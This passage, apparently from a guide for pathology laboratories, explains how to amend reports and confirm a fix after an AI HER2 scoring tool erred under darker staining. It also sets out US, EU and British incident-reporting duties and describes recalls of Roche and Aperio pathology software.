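The phone call matters because, as the College of American Pathologists notes about corrections after sign-out, patients often see their results before their doctor does, and the surgeon named on the original request may have handed the patient over to an oncologist. An amended report sent only to the surgeon might not reach the person prescribing the drug.

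The college also suggests tracking amended reports as a quality measure. The laboratory should record the reason for each amendment, because otherwise a thorough investigation that corrects 25 reports will look like a sudden fall in the pathologists' performance.

In a drug trial, the laboratory should tell the sponsor before it changes any scores. The sponsor has to decide whether to rescore every biopsy or only the affected ones, preferably before anyone knows which patients received the drug.

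### Confirming the fix

The laboratory should set its criteria for restarting the AI score before it sees the new results. It first stains a set of archived tumours, including plenty of 0, 1+ and 2+ cases, with the replacement antibody and checks that the AI scores match those from before March. It then turns the AI score back on and has every case read independently for the next month.

In that month, the scores differ in 17 of 200 cases, and the AI score is higher in 9 of them. At the March rate, about 30 cases would have differed, and the chance of seeing 17 or fewer would have been below 1%. The nearly even split between higher and lower AI scores is further evidence that the fault has gone. If the laboratory had checked only 20 cases, it would have expected three differences at the March rate, too few to tell whether anything had improved.

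### Who must report, and when

A laboratory's legal duties in the US are limited. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the duties of "device user facilities", which include hospitals and outpatient diagnostic facilities but not doctors' offices. The table also lists the duties of manufacturers in the European Union and Great Britain.

| Who | Event | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
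| US user facility | Death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| US user facility | Serious injury of this kind | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| US user facility | Malfunction without death or serious injury | No duty to report | – |
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if urgent action is needed |
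| EU manufacturer, under the IVDR | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Manufacturer selling in Great Britain | Serious incident | MHRA | The same limits as in the EU |

US facilities must also send the FDA an annual summary of their death and serious injury reports by 1 January.

In the HER2 example, no patient has died or suffered a serious injury, so a US laboratory would not have to report to the FDA or either manufacturer. If one of the patients wrongly scored 3+ developed heart failure on a HER2-targeted drug, the laboratory would have to report it to the manufacturer within 10 work days of learning of it. The laboratory should not wait to establish the cause, because US rules cover injuries to which a device "may have" contributed, including through user error.

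The laboratory should write to the manufacturers anyway. Any written or spoken allegation of a fault counts as a complaint, and the manufacturer must evaluate whether it is reportable. The antibody's manufacturer needs to know because other laboratories may have the same batch. The software's manufacturer may want to warn its customers that the tool is sensitive to darker staining. The laboratory can also report voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's safety reporting programme.

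The IVDR is better suited to diagnostic errors. An incident can be serious if it led or might have led to serious harm, even indirectly, so a wrong score that a pathologist caught in time may still count as serious. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in erroneous results compared with the performance they claimed for the product. This could cover a systematic discrepancy that had not yet harmed anyone, but a manufacturer can calculate such a trend only if laboratories report their discrepancies to it. The IVDR encourages laboratories to report, and some countries go further, such as Germany, which requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents.

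Article 73 of the EU AI Act will add little to the reporting duties for most wrong scores. It generally requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. But as adopted in 2024, it limits this duty for diagnostic products to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and leaves health incidents to the IVDR. Software that consistently scored tumours wrongly in one ethnic group might cause both kinds of incident. The high-risk rules do not apply to pathology software until August 2028.

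In Great Britain, manufacturers have had stricter monitoring and reporting duties since June 2025. Laboratory staff in England and Wales can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

### Recalls of pathology software

A recall in the US can be a software update or a letter explaining how to avoid a fault, and does not necessarily involve returning the product.

The most relevant recent example is the recall of navify Digital Pathology, Roche's viewing and image management software. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall navify Digital Pathology software* (2026), two customers outside the US complained that images did not match their labels. In some cases with several specimens and a particular style of specimen name, the software could link an image to the wrong specimen or slide. The FDA lists the cause as "software design". Roche told users that, until a corrected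 version was ready, they should check each image's label against the information elsewhere in the viewer before analysing the image.

The notice does not mention AI scores, but a fault like this could go undetected by most of the checks on them. If the viewer shows specimen B under the label for specimen A, the AI score and the pathologist's score could both be right for the tissue on screen but wrong for specimen A, and the discrepancy log would record an agreement.

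Roche started the recall on 20 April 2026, wrote to customers on 1 May and planned to release the fix on 8 May. The FDA didn't post the record in its public database until 7 August, so a laboratory that relied on the database would have learned of the fault three months after the planned fix. Laboratories should make sure that the manufacturer's letters reach someone who will act on them.

An older recall did concern software that scores HER2 and hormone receptors. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1152-2014* describes a 2014 notice in which Aperio clarified the use of its image analysis products with products meant only for research. The notice included updated manuals so that the hardware and software instructions matched, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall ScanScope System*. The notice did not report a wrong score.

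Neither of these recalls, nor that of the Aperio scanners, began because an algorithm had analysed tissue incorrectly. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the FDA has authorised few algorithms of this kind and US laboratories do not have to report malfunctions that cause no serious injury. A wrong score that a pathologist catches usually causes no injury. If the pathologist accepts it, the patient may be harmed months later in another hospital, where nobody connects the harm with the software. Even when a report reaches the database, a cause such as "software design" does not distinguish a model that analysed the tissue incorrectly from a viewer that mixed up two labels.

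A useful complaint to a manufacturer includes the software version, scanner, stain and batch, the number of cases reviewed, the number that differed, and the direction of the differences. The laboratory can also attach a few de-identified images so that the manufacturer can run the software on them and see whether it gets the same scores.
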